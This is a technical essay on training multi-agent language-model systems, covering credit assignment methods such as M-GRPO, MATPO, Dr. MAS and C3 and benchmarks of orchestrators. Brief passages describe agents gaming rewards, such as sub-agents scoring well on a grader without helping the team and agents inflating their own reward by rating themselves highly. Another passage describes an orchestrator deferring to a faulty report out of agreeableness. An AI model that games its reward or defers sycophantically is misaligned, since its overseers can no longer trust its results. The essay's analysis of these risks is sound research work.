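An exact Shapley calculation for 100 agents could require the score of every possible group of agents, and there are 2^100 groups (about 1.3 × 10^30). Designers therefore have to estimate each agent's credit by sampling orders in which the agents join the team. Each order requires up to 100 team evaluations, so assigning credit for a single rollout with 100 sampled orders requires up to 10,000.

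Even 100 sampled orders may be too few. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and adding an agent never lowers the score, the Shapley values of a successful team of 100 agents add up to 1, and a typical value is about 0.01. After 100 sampled orders, the standard error for such an agent is also about 0.01.

Difference rewards take less compute, since they need only one evaluation per agent, with that agent removed. But each evaluation must hold the other agents' results fixed. In the additive model from earlier, the difference is then exactly X_i, with no noise from the other agents. If the other 99 agents instead run again, with new random results, the difference has variance 199σ², about twice that of the shared reward.

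Another option is to estimate each agent's contribution from ordinary training data. Ben-Gal and Tong tested this on school mathematics problems. Small language models answered in parallel, and a router chose one answer at random for grading. Before training, the shared reward was about twice as noisy as their estimated difference reward with three agents, 7 times as noisy with six and 11 times as noisy with nine.

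In nine-agent teams, copies of an agent trained on the estimate beat copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of the three main learning rates, 4 of 10 shared-reward copies ended more than 5 percentage points below the untrained model, and none of the others did. A separate test with three agents found no benefit from training on the estimate. The agents also worked independently, which makes credit easier to assign than in a swarm whose members use each other's results.

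Estimation can also add more noise than it removes. With a trained router, a similar estimate became about 15 times as noisy as the shared reward because it divides by the probability that the router picks each agent, and some of those probabilities had become very small.

### COMA, VDN and QMIX

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning worked on these problems before language-model agents existed. COMA, from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), uses a critic, a model that predicts the team's score from the situation and everyone's actions. For each agent, it compares the action taken with the agent's average behaviour while holding the other agents' actions fixed:

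A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b) Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by b)

Here Q is the critic's prediction, s the situation, a everyone's actions, and π_i(b) the probability that agent i chooses action b. If an agent searches 60% of the time and idles 40%, and the critic predicts a score of 0.8 for searching and 0.5 for idling, the baseline is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Searching then has an advantage of +0.12 and idling has −0.18. If the agent's action makes no difference to the predicted score, its advantage is 0, so an idle agent no longer gets credit for a success.

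Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the update, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent took. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes the baseline as a way to assign credit as well as reduce noise. COMA did better than comparable methods at controlling units in the game StarCraft, but its developers left large teams to future work because a central critic gets harder to train as the team grows.

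Value decomposition instead learns a value for each agent's action and combines these values into a prediction for the team. Value Decomposition Networks (VDN) add the values, but a sum can't represent the task with A, B and C. Adding C to A and B changes nothing, so C's value must be 0. B's value must also be 0, because adding B to A and C changes nothing. A's value would then have to be 1, but A fails when it works alone.

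QMIX can combine the agents' values in any way that ensures raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. It can represent the A, B and C task but not the two-archives task, where choosing X is good or bad depending on the other agent's choice. QMIX might still find a good pair of choices there, but its predictions for some other pairs would be wrong.

Yang and Liu argue that noise still grows with team size in COMA, QMIX and difference rewards. Their main comparison doesn't test this claim, because it uses two other learning methods. Their own method handled 1,500 agents by using engineering models of a well-run system, such as one with evenly loaded servers. Few research or writing tasks have a comparable model of a good result.

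### Why teams of language models strain these methods

COMA's baseline averages over every action an agent could take, which is easy in a game with only a few moves. But a 200-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^1000 possible versions, too many to average over. Training can sample a few alternatives instead, but it then has to predict the outcome of each or run it to find out.

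The team also changes from run to run. An orchestrator may start 40 sub-agents in one rollout and 90 in the next, so sub-agent 57 exists in only one. MA-POCA, a relative of COMA described in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), handles teams whose size varies over time. It helps assign credit among the agents present, but it doesn't help judge the orchestrator's decision to create them. Zhang lists a version of the Shapley value for such changing teams as an open problem.

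It isn't clear what removing sub-agent 57 should mean. Training could delete its report and keep everything else, or rerun the task and let the orchestrator start a replacement. The two tests can give opposite answers when the report is essential but another sub-agent could easily have written it.

If other sub-agents used notes from number 57, deleting those notes changes what they would have done, so they have to run again. In a chain of planner, solver and critic, removing the solver may leave nothing to run. Replacing the solver's output with its average behaviour, as Ben-Gal and Tong suggest, avoids this problem but requires more runs or a model that predicts their results.

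These extra runs take a lot of compute because each one may involve thousands of steps. Most academic methods in Zhang's survey used training runs of up to about 100 decisions, whereas Moonshot AI reports swarms that take thousands of steps. The academic results may therefore overstate how well these methods would assign credit in a large swarm.

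## Training the orchestrator and sub-agents together

Joint training updates the sub-agents along with the orchestrator, so the sub-agents can learn to work for that particular orchestrator. For example, a sub-agent that puts its findings after pages of background material can learn to put them first. The orchestrator can then delegate jobs that it would otherwise have learned not to delegate.

One drawback of joint training is that it takes more computing power. Frozen sub-agents still have to run, because the orchestrator needs their results, but their weights don't have to be updated. In the earlier example of a run with 303 steps, PARL learns from three of them, while joint training has to process all 303. If a sub-agent has its own weights, training it also takes memory and hardware for a second model. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained an orchestrator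 and a sub-agent on 64 GPUs, but needed only 32 for the single agent they used as a comparison.

Joint training also brings back the two problems that freezing the sub-agents avoids. A shared reward depends on every agent's luck, and each agent has to learn while its teammates are changing. The methods below all include the team's result in the reward, but they differ in how they turn that result into an advantage for each role, agent or message.

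### Separate models with separate advantages

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, gave the orchestrator and the sub-agent separate weights, both starting from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The orchestrator plans, delegates and writes the answer, and the sub-agent searches the web and reads pages. Their method, M-GRPO, extends the group-relative formula to these two levels.

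When its output has a valid format, each agent receives

R_main = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × correct answer

R_sub = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × correct answer + 0.5 × quality

and otherwise it receives 0. "Correct answer" refers to the orchestrator's final answer in both lines, and "quality" is a language model's grade for the sub-agent's own work. For each question, training compares orchestrators with orchestrators and sub-agent runs with sub-agent runs:

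A_main = (R_main − mean of R_main) / standard deviation of R_main

A_sub = (R_sub − mean of R_sub) / standard deviation of R_sub

The sub-agent's reward combines the team's result with a grade for the quality of its own work. Suppose the grade runs from 0 to 1. A sub-agent graded 0.9 in a rollout with a wrong final answer gets 0.1 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.55, while one graded 0.2 in a successful rollout gets 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.60. A sub-agent that does poor work in a successful rollout can therefore get slightly more reward than one that does good work in a failed rollout. Within a single rollout, the team's result is the same for every call, so differences in reward come mostly from the grade.

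Hong and colleagues call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. They say more weight on the team's result would make the updates noisier, and more weight on the grade would let the sub-agent score well without helping the team. That is plausible, but their ablations vary other parts of the method, not this balance.

A local score can come from labelled intermediate steps instead of a language model's judgement of quality. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (a 2026 paper on medical agents) rewards a supervising agent for calling the right sub-agents as well as for reaching the right conclusion. With the sub-agents frozen, this combined reward led to better choices of sub-agents and higher final accuracy than rewarding the conclusion alone. It requires training data that include the right intermediate steps, which are seldom available for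 open-ended research tasks.

M-GRPO also has to handle a varying number of calls, because the orchestrator may call the sub-agent twice in one rollout and twelve times in another. Training software works most easily with fixed-size batches, so Hong and colleagues use eight sub-agent runs from each rollout. If a rollout has only two, the software copies them at random until there are eight, and if it has twelve, the software drops four at random. With eight rollouts per question, this always gives 64 sub-agent runs. As a side effect, a sub-agent run counts for more when the orchestrator made few calls.

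Hong and colleagues tested whether training the orchestrator and sub-agent together works better than training only the orchestrator. They first trained both agents on easy questions to teach them the output format. In the second stage, which used questions that an untrained team rarely solved, they either kept training both agents or froze the sub-agent. Joint training did better throughout this stage on three web research benchmarks, including GAIA. A single trained agent earned the lowest training rewards, but it also had half the hardware.

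Hong and colleagues show these results as learning curves, averaged over three test runs of each checkpoint. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on the test scores, but it doesn't measure how much the curves would differ if the training were repeated. The sub-agent also had its own grader during joint training, so part of the gain may come from that extra feedback.

### One model in both roles

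Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, present MATPO, a method that uses a single 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both orchestrator and sub-agent and assigns its role through the prompt. Separate models would each need their own engine, whereas MATPO needs only one and fits into existing training software.

The orchestrator's final answer can be checked, but the subtasks it creates have no reference answers. MATPO therefore computes the usual group-relative advantage for each orchestrator rollout and copies it to every sub-agent run in that rollout. As a result, in a successful rollout, a sub-agent that wasted its searches gets the same advantage as the one that found the answer. The reward used to compute the advantage weights a correct answer nine times as heavily as valid tool calls.

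Mo and colleagues trained on questions that take several searches to answer, then tested on three other sets:

| Benchmark | Single agent, trained | MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 32.16% | 42.60% |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.14% | 33.00% |
| FRAMES | 56.22% | 63.64% |

GAIA-text has only 103 questions, so the gain is about eleven questions. The single agent also got worse on GAIA-text and FRAMES after 120 training steps, while MATPO kept improving. A trained team can therefore beat a trained single agent even with such a crude division of credit. But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of training the sub-agents, because Mo and colleagues did not test a version with the sub-agents frozen.

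Some of the gain had little to do with credit assignment. Accuracy rose substantially when the sub-agent's prompt repeated the user's original question, and rose again when each sub-agent had to end with a summary. Without the summary, the orchestrator sometimes received an unfinished tool call instead of an answer. Both changes improve the information the agents pass to each other, and a system with frozen sub-agents could adopt them too.

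Mo and colleagues also describe runs in which the orchestrator spotted a fault in a sub-agent's report, then dropped its objection and sent the search in the wrong direction. They suspect this happened because the software presented each report as a message from the user, and language models tend to go along with users.

### When one role usually scores higher

M-GRPO compares each role's scores only with other scores for the same role. Suppose a searcher and a coder are scored separately over four rollouts of a task, with the searcher's scores near 0.9 and the coder's near 0.2. All eight scores together have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.352. The searcher's scores have a mean of 0.90 and the coder's a mean of 0.20, each with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

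| Agent and result | Reward | Advantage, common mean | Advantage, separate means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, best | 0.95 | +1.14 | +1.41 |
| Searcher, typical (two rollouts) | 0.90 | +0.99 | 0 |
| Searcher, worst | 0.85 | +0.85 | −1.41 |
| Coder, best | 0.25 | −0.85 | +1.41 |
| Coder, typical (two rollouts) | 0.20 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Coder, worst | 0.15 | −1.14 | −1.41 |

All of the searcher's rewards are above the common mean and all of the coder's are below it, so the update makes everything the searcher did more likely, including its worst search, and everything the coder did less likely, including its best program. An agent's best and worst advantages differ by 0.28 under the common mean, compared with 2.83 under separate means, so the common mean makes the part of the signal that distinguishes good work from bad ten times weaker.

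Over a very large number of rollouts, the one-sided push would cancel out. An agent's probabilities have to add up to one, so pushing up every action in proportion to how often the agent takes it leaves the policy unchanged. But four rollouts contain only a few of the possible actions, so the searcher drifts towards whatever it happened to do, and the coder drifts away from its recent attempts towards others that may be worse.

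*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for teams with a shared reward. All the agents in a rollout get the same score, so their average scores differ only because they take part in different rollouts or take different numbers of steps in them. If the searcher averaged 0.9 and the coder 0.2, the searcher would have worked mostly in successful rollouts and the coder mostly in failed ones.

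Dr. MAS gives each agent k its own mean and standard deviation:

A_k = (R − μ_k) / σ_k

Here μ_k and σ_k come only from the steps in which agent k was active. If an agent takes ten steps in a rollout, that rollout's reward counts ten times.

Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed, and a search agent acts in two of them, once in a success and once in the failure. The common mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the agent gets +0.38 for the success and −2.65 for the failure. With its own mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.5, it gets +1 and −1. Feng and colleagues show that a common baseline multiplies the typical squared size of an agent's update by about

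(σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²) / σ²

where μ and σ belong to the whole group. In this example the factor is (0.25 + 0.141) / 0.109, or about 3.6. With separate baselines it is 1. Occasional very large updates can wreck a policy, so bringing the factor down should make training more stable. If the search agent had worked only in the failed rollout, its own standard deviation would be zero and it would learn nothing from the group.

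Feng and colleagues tested two small teams of Qwen models. In mathematics, one agent proposed solutions and another accepted them or asked for another attempt. In search, a verifier decided whether the team needed more evidence, and then called either a search agent or an agent that wrote the answer. These are averages over 16 attempts per question:

| Task and models | Single agent | Team, common baseline | Team, Dr. MAS |
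|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B, shared weights | 55.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| Mathematics, 4B, separate weights | 55.9% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, 8B, shared weights | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, 8B, separate weights | 56.6% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, 3B, shared weights | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Search, 3B, separate weights | 32.5% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, 7B, shared weights | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% |
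| Search, 7B, separate weights | 42.1% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The team in the last row gained by far the most. With the common baseline, it learned never to call the search agent, and its accuracy fell well below that of a single agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the large updates. In a further test on the same team, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 39.1% when each agent had its own mean, to 42.9% when each had its own standard deviation, and to 43.8% when each had both.

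The paper's headline improvement of 15.2% on search is relative. The average gain is 5.3 percentage points, or 1.8 without the team that collapsed. The method therefore looks more useful for preventing an occasional collapse than for steadily improving accuracy. It also leaves much of the credit problem unsolved, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, because two search agents with the same role and final reward would still get equal credit.

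### Asking what one agent added

Separate baselines correct for differences between roles, but they can't identify an agent that adds nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's result with the result when one agent is missing, which is a difference reward in practice. In its two-agent team, one agent thinks about a mathematics problem and the other uses those thoughts to solve it.

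The thinker's contribution depends on how the solver does with the thinker's notes and without them. It is 0 if the solver gets the answer right both times, 1 if it succeeds only with the notes, and −1 if it succeeds alone but the notes cause it to get the answer wrong.

Li and colleagues also test a second method, SEPO, in which agents rate their own and each other's work. Because an agent could raise its own reward by rating itself highly, they limit the influence of these ratings so that the reward still depends mainly on the checked answer. Explicit credit often helped, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

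*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which uses Shapley values instead. As in MATPO, one model plays both the orchestrator and the sub-agents, but SHARP adds each agent's Shapley-based contribution to the reward. With one orchestrator and three sub-agents, there are only eight groups to compare, because every group needs the orchestrator to assign the work. A much larger team would still need sampling.

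### Credit for a single message

If an agent sends one decisive message and twenty useless ones, a score for the whole agent can't separate them. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State*, assigns credit to individual messages. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes another, and lets the team continue to the end.

Suppose an orchestrator has four possible instructions for a sub-agent, and C3 continues the run four times from each. The first instruction leads to three successes, the second to one and the others to two each. The average success rate is 0.5, so the first instruction gets an advantage of +0.25, the second −0.25 and the others 0. E³-Orch evaluates the orchestrator's plans in much the same way, while C3 can evaluate a message from any agent in the team.

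In tests on a chain of two agents, C3 used four continuations to rank alternative messages, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on sixteen. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 came close to the best score the test allowed. A critic, the kind of model COMA uses to predict the team's score, reached 0.29 after training on the same rollouts.

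C3 also trained a two-agent team better than MAGRPO, a group-relative method for teams and the stronger of the baselines. It used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, which relies on a critic, because it regenerates only the messages after the one being tested.

That saving probably disappears in long runs. Zhang notes that C3 takes more compute as the trace gets longer and the number of messages grows. In a chain of two messages, testing one alternative for each means writing three messages, two for the first test and one for the second. In a chain of 100, it means writing 5,050. A designer could test only a few messages, but would then need some other way to guess which ones matter.

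C3 also depends on the trace containing everything that later agents read. This holds for two agents passing text to each other, but not if they also use live websites or files that the software doesn't restore.

### Training for wide search

Most of these experiments have two or three roles and little parallel work. *WideSeek-R1*, a 2026 paper on broad information seeking, uses tasks closer to those Moonshot AI trained K2.5 for. It trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to collect many separate facts at once, with a lead agent that can start up to ten parallel sub-agents in each turn. Half the training data is tasks built for this purpose, and the other half is ordinary search questions.

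The agents search a stored 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web. This makes training cheaper, and the same search always returns the same pages. That stability would also suit a method like C3, which has to replay part of a run. But the agents get no practice with broken pages, conflicting sources or new information.

*WideSeek-R1* compares its trained team with the same team before training, to measure the effect of training, and with a single agent trained using the same data and tools, to measure the effect of having a team. Neither comparison can separate the benefit of training the sub-agents from that of training the lead agent alone.

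The single agent is also limited to far fewer turns than the team. It can take up to 50, while the lead agent can take ten and each of its sub-agents can take 20. If the lead agent starts ten sub-agents in each of nine turns and answers in the tenth, the sub-agents can take up to 1,800 turns in total, 36 times the single agent's limit. The shared data and tools make the comparison fairer, but the team could win partly because it searches more.

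### OpenAI's account of its training

OpenAI has worked on this for at least two years. In September 2024 it was recruiting for a multi-agent research team, according to The Decoder's *What comes after o1*, and Noam Brown described the approach as "a path to even better AI reasoning." In June 2025 he was still saying that AI systems worked in isolation, and he gave few details of what OpenAI was trying.

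According to Understanding AI's summary of interviews Brown gave in September 2026, the training gives the models other agents to work with and tools for messaging them, and also encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train." OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to think alone. They tended to keep working by themselves, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

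This resembles serial collapse, although Brown said the difficulty was in receiving messages as well as in delegating. He attributed OpenAI's progress mainly to its models becoming more general and capable, and didn't say what else changed.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the other agents in its model's training are frozen copies or are learning at the same time, so the training may not be joint. A common objective suggests a shared reward, but the company hasn't said whether an agent's own contribution affects its score, how many agents train together, or whether messages are rewarded separately. Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of the methods above its training resembles, or how much of its swarms' behaviour comes from the training rather than from more capable models.

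### Choosing a method

Frozen sub-agents still make sense when they already do their jobs well, or when the developer can use them only through another company's service and can't change their weights. They also suit very large teams. Moonshot AI trained K2.5 as an orchestrator to direct up to 100 sub-agents. The joint training methods in this section have mostly been tried on teams of two or three, although *WideSeek-R1* allows ten sub-agents at a time.

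If the sub-agents' own work is limiting the team's performance, MATPO is the simplest way to start training them because it needs only one model and no separate grader. Its equal division of credit is less of a problem when each rollout has only a few sub-agent runs. M-GRPO makes more sense when the roles need different skills, the developer has the resources for two models, and a grader can judge the subtasks reliably. If the grader is unreliable, half of the sub-agent's reward would reinforce the wrong behavior.

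Separate models can also save money after training. Feng and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter verifier but replaced the search and answer agents with 3-billion-parameter models. Accuracy hardly changed, while the cost of running the team fell by 41.8% and the delay by 31.6%.

Separate baselines for each role are worth trying in almost any team with a shared reward, since they change only two numbers in the formula and require no extra runs. They help least when all the agents take part in every rollout for similar numbers of steps, because the agents' averages are then nearly the same. They are unnecessary in C3, which already compares each message with alternatives from the same point.

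Removing agents or estimating Shapley values is reasonable for a small team if some members may be contributing nothing and extra runs take little compute. C3 suits short runs that depend on a few messages and that the software can replay exactly, such as a planner and a solver working on a mathematics problem. For a swarm taking thousands of steps on the live web, both approaches would need far more runs than the original task, and C3 could not reliably restore the same conditions.

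## Measuring what a trained orchestrator adds

A trained swarm usually uses more computing power than an ordinary single agent, spreads its reading over many context windows and divides the work, and its orchestrator has had extra training. If the swarm scores higher, any of these differences could be the reason.

### What to compare it with

Suppose five systems get these scores on one benchmark (the numbers are invented):

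| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Lone agent | 60 |
| Lone agent with good context management | 70 |
| The same agent with as much total compute as the swarm | 73 |
| Swarm with an untrained orchestrator | 75 |
| Swarm with a trained orchestrator | 80 |

The trained swarm beats the plain single agent by 20 points, and training the orchestrator accounts for 5 of them. Context management accounts for 10, extra compute for 3 and dividing the work for 2. Adding the improvements in a different order could change these shares, because extra compute may be useless to an agent whose context is already full.

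The swarm is 7 points ahead of a well-run single agent on the same budget, which is the main thing someone choosing a product needs to know. Judging whether a training method like PARL works requires the last two rows.

Those two rows should use identical sub-agents, tools and step limits. Dang and colleagues compared Puppeteer before and after training in this way. The untrained orchestrator should also have a good prompt, since a poor one makes the training look better than it is. Gao and colleagues' SwarmExp improved orchestrators without changing their weights. It extracts lessons from earlier runs, including notes on what each available model is good at, and adds them to the orchestrator's context. If such lessons close most of the gap between the untrained and trained orchestrators, training may not be worthwhile.

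If the same weights run both the orchestrator and the lone agent, learning to delegate may have made the model worse at working alone, which would exaggerate the swarm's lead. MATPO (Mo et al.) avoids this problem by training a separate single agent for the comparison.

Matching the compute is hard because a lone agent can use extra compute well or badly. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and writing formal proofs. On one machine-learning task, classifying the nodes of a graph, a lone agent averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Running two agents separately for 6 hours each and keeping the better result was a better use of the same 12 agent-hours, and letting the two share notes was better still.

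A developer who compares a swarm with one agent left running for a very long time has therefore matched the compute but chosen a weak baseline. Repeated attempts are a stronger baseline if something can pick out the best one. Wang and colleagues' tasks all had an automatic scorer, but a request for a market report has none, so choosing among twenty drafts becomes part of the problem.

### Quality, time and cost

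A swarm can be ahead on quality, elapsed time or total cost and behind on the others, so a single score isn't enough. *Evolving Agent Teams* compares a team with a lone agent running the same model on the same budget. In the first test, each spent $300 speeding up GPU code. The team made the code 2.13 times as fast, and the lone agent made it 1.65 times as fast.

The second test started from a program that a team had already made about 3.2 times as fast, and gave the team and the lone agent 20 hours each to improve it. The lone agent worked more slowly, spending only $200 in that time and reaching a further speed-up of 1.047 times. The team was only slightly ahead after spending the same amount, at 1.056, but it went on to spend $509 and reached 1.083. It therefore did better in equal time, at about two and a half times the cost.

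Teams don't always save time either. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams scored higher than a single agent on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, with the largest gains on easy tasks, but they cost more and took longer.

A comparison can also hold elapsed time equal. *Avalon-M1* (2026) includes a test on research tasks in which a lone agent and an organisation of up to eight hired agents each had 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to gather material. The organisation did worse only at 3 minutes, when planning and hiring used up much of the time. Eight agents can do far more work than one in the same 20 minutes, so the result is useful to someone in a hurry but doesn't show that the organisation was efficient. The limit covered only the research, and neither side had a time limit for writing the final report.

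### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI reports these results for K2.5:

| Benchmark | Swarm | Lone agent | Lone agent with context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 78.4% | 60.6% | 74.9% |
| WideSearch | 79.0% | 72.7% | – |

On BrowseComp, the swarm scores 17.8 points higher than the plain lone agent and 3.5 points higher than the lone agent with context management. Context management recovers 14.3 of the 17.8 points, or about 80%, without any sub-agents. Most of the 17.8-point lead reflects how badly a lone agent does when its context window fills up, a problem that can also be reduced without a swarm.

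WideSearch tasks involve compiling a large table of facts. The score used here, item-level F1, combines the share of submitted entries that are correct with the share of required entries that were found. The swarm scores 6.3 points higher than the lone agent, or 6.2 points higher using the lone agent's score of 72.8% from the technical report's introduction. A lone agent with context management might close part of this gap too, and Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator on this kind of broad search.

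The company reports that the swarm runs 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent on WideSearch, so the advertised 4.5 is the top of a range on one benchmark. The headline claim includes this speedup and the rise in accuracy but omits the total work done. For example, if 20 sub-agents were busy throughout a run that finished 4.5 times faster, the swarm would do 20/4.5, or about 4.4, times as much work as the single agent.

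Neither benchmark comparison includes the same swarm with an untrained orchestrator, so the results can't show how much the training added. They are evidence for the whole product, which combines separate contexts, extra compute and a trained orchestrator. The best sign that PARL itself improved something is still Moonshot AI's training chart, which covers neither benchmark.

### SwarmBench

SwarmBench, which Gao and colleagues published in August 2026, tests orchestrators independently of the companies that make them. It has 400 samples across eight tasks in three groups:

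- Splitting work: downloading batches of files, answering questions about more than 24 documents at once, and solving hard mathematics problems.
- Delegating: reviewing a research paper from several perspectives, finding the cause of a software failure, and exploring a map for keys and treasure chests with two kinds of sub-agent.
- Combining results: writing a long survey from several papers, and filling in a table from a wide web search.

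All ten orchestrators had to delegate, since they had no tools of their own, and they chose their sub-agents from the same pool of models. This table has the average over all eight tasks and the three tasks closest to K2.5's training:

| Model and role | Average | Batch download | Many documents | Wide search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, orchestrator | 50.49 | 87.84 | 48.82 | 38.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, orchestrator | 43.51 | 61.50 | 46.90 | 31.67 |
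| Claude Haiku 4.5, orchestrator | 33.05 | 34.30 | 40.36 | 19.05 |
| Kimi K2.5, orchestrator | 32.81 | 36.48 | 22.53 | 12.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, alone | 23.76 | 40.11 | 16.10 | 7.01 |

K2.5 came ninth out of ten, even though it was trained to orchestrate. Moonshot AI lists file downloading, long documents and wide search among K2.5's training tasks, and the model did badly on all three. On batch downloading, four of the six models in the sub-agent pool scored higher working alone than K2.5 did when it could delegate to any of the six.

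This result suggests that skill at directing one set of sub-agents may not carry over to another, but it doesn't prove that PARL failed. In training, K2.5's orchestrator could use tools itself and worked with sub-agents made from Moonshot AI's own checkpoints. In this test it had no tools and directed other sub-agents. Every model scored low on wide search, so K2.5's 12.05 isn't comparable with the 79.0% on WideSearch. K2.5 was the best of the open-source models at finding causes of failure and at the treasure hunt, though no orchestrator scored above about 10 on either.

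K2.5 did seem to keep one trained behavior, running many sub-agents in parallel. It had the most running at once of all ten orchestrators, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues measured the saving by dividing the time the work would have taken in sequence by the time it actually took. Running many sub-agents saves little time if some of them wait for others or repeat their work.

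Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model with scores both as an orchestrator and alone. Orchestrating raised its average by 9.3 points, with a large gain on the questions about many documents, but lowered its scores on batch downloading and on finding the cause of failures. The comparison does not control for compute, and Haiku could call on other models when it orchestrated. GPT-5.4 has no score for working alone, so its first place shows that it orchestrates better than the other models, but not that orchestrating beats working alone.

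To find out where runs went wrong, Gao and colleagues had a language model grade the orchestration. Splitting the task caused the most trouble in mathematics, and merging the results caused the most trouble in survey writing and wide search. Spending more helped on mathematics and batch downloading, but on most other tasks some cheap runs already scored close to the best.

### When an orchestrator helps and when it hurts

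SwarmBench gives little help in deciding whether to use a team at all. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google-led study first posted in December 2025, addressed that question by comparing lone agents with four kinds of team. One design had an orchestrator, one had agents debating as peers, one combined the two, and in the last the agents worked separately and software joined their outputs. The study tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using six benchmarks and nine models ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

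| Benchmark | Lone agent | With an orchestrator | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1%, orchestrator |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7%, debate |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4%, debate |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1%, combined design |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0%, separate agents |
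| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6%, combined design |

The orchestrator helped a great deal on one benchmark, hurt badly on two and made little difference on the others. (The paper's headline gain of 80.8% on Finance Agent is relative, and amounts to 28 percentage points.)

Kim and colleagues use recorded runs to explain the extremes. In Finance Agent, a question about a company splits naturally into news, official filings and effects on operations, which three sub-agents can research separately. In PlanCraft, a lone agent crafts an item by looking up the recipe and moving the materials into place. A team of three agents assigned one to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for planning.

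A lone agent that already does well leaves a team less to gain. Kim and colleagues go further, concluding from the data as a whole that extra agents tend to hurt once a lone agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, but this threshold has exceptions. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on Finance Agent and 79% with an orchestrator, and on Workbench, debate improved on a lone agent's score of 62.9%. The statistical term behind the threshold also lost significance once the analysis allowed for the data coming from only six benchmarks.

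The formula picked the best design in 87% of the combinations held back for testing. It predicted the actual scores much less accurately, accounting for only about 37% of their variation. It may be useful for choosing between designs on familiar kinds of task, but it is little help in predicting how well a new system will work.

It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for lone agents and 21.5 for teams with an orchestrator, although the two had almost the same success rate. If token use had been equal, these figures would be almost the same too. Perhaps the matching left out messages between agents, in which case the teams used more compute than the design suggests.

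Such a small token budget also limits how far the study's results apply to large swarms. Splitting 4,800 tokens among 100 agents would leave each with 48, hardly enough to read an instruction. Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents. They warn that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens to reason well, but this assumes a fixed budget. A company running a swarm normally increases the budget with the number of agents.

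The orchestrators in this study had no special training for the role, so the table is closer to a baseline for a trained orchestrator than a measure of how well one performs. It is also unclear whether the orchestrator is the right part to train. In a further test on BrowseComp-Plus, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak sub-agents, for all three companies' models. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents (0.42) even beat a team of only strong models (0.32). A developer who upgrades both the orchestrator and the sub-agents at once should therefore test each change separately.

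### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues also sorted the agents' mistakes by type. These are the rates they found for three of them:

| Mistake | Lone agent | Separate agents | Orchestrator | Debate | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | – |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | – |
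| Failing to coordinate | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

When agents work separately and software joins their outputs, one agent's mistake enters the answer unchecked. An orchestrator can compare the outputs first and catch a contradiction, unless all its sub-agents share the error. Peer agents can also correct one another through debate. Combining an orchestrator with peer debate adds more ways for agents to misread messages or duplicate work, and coordination failures rise to 12.4%.

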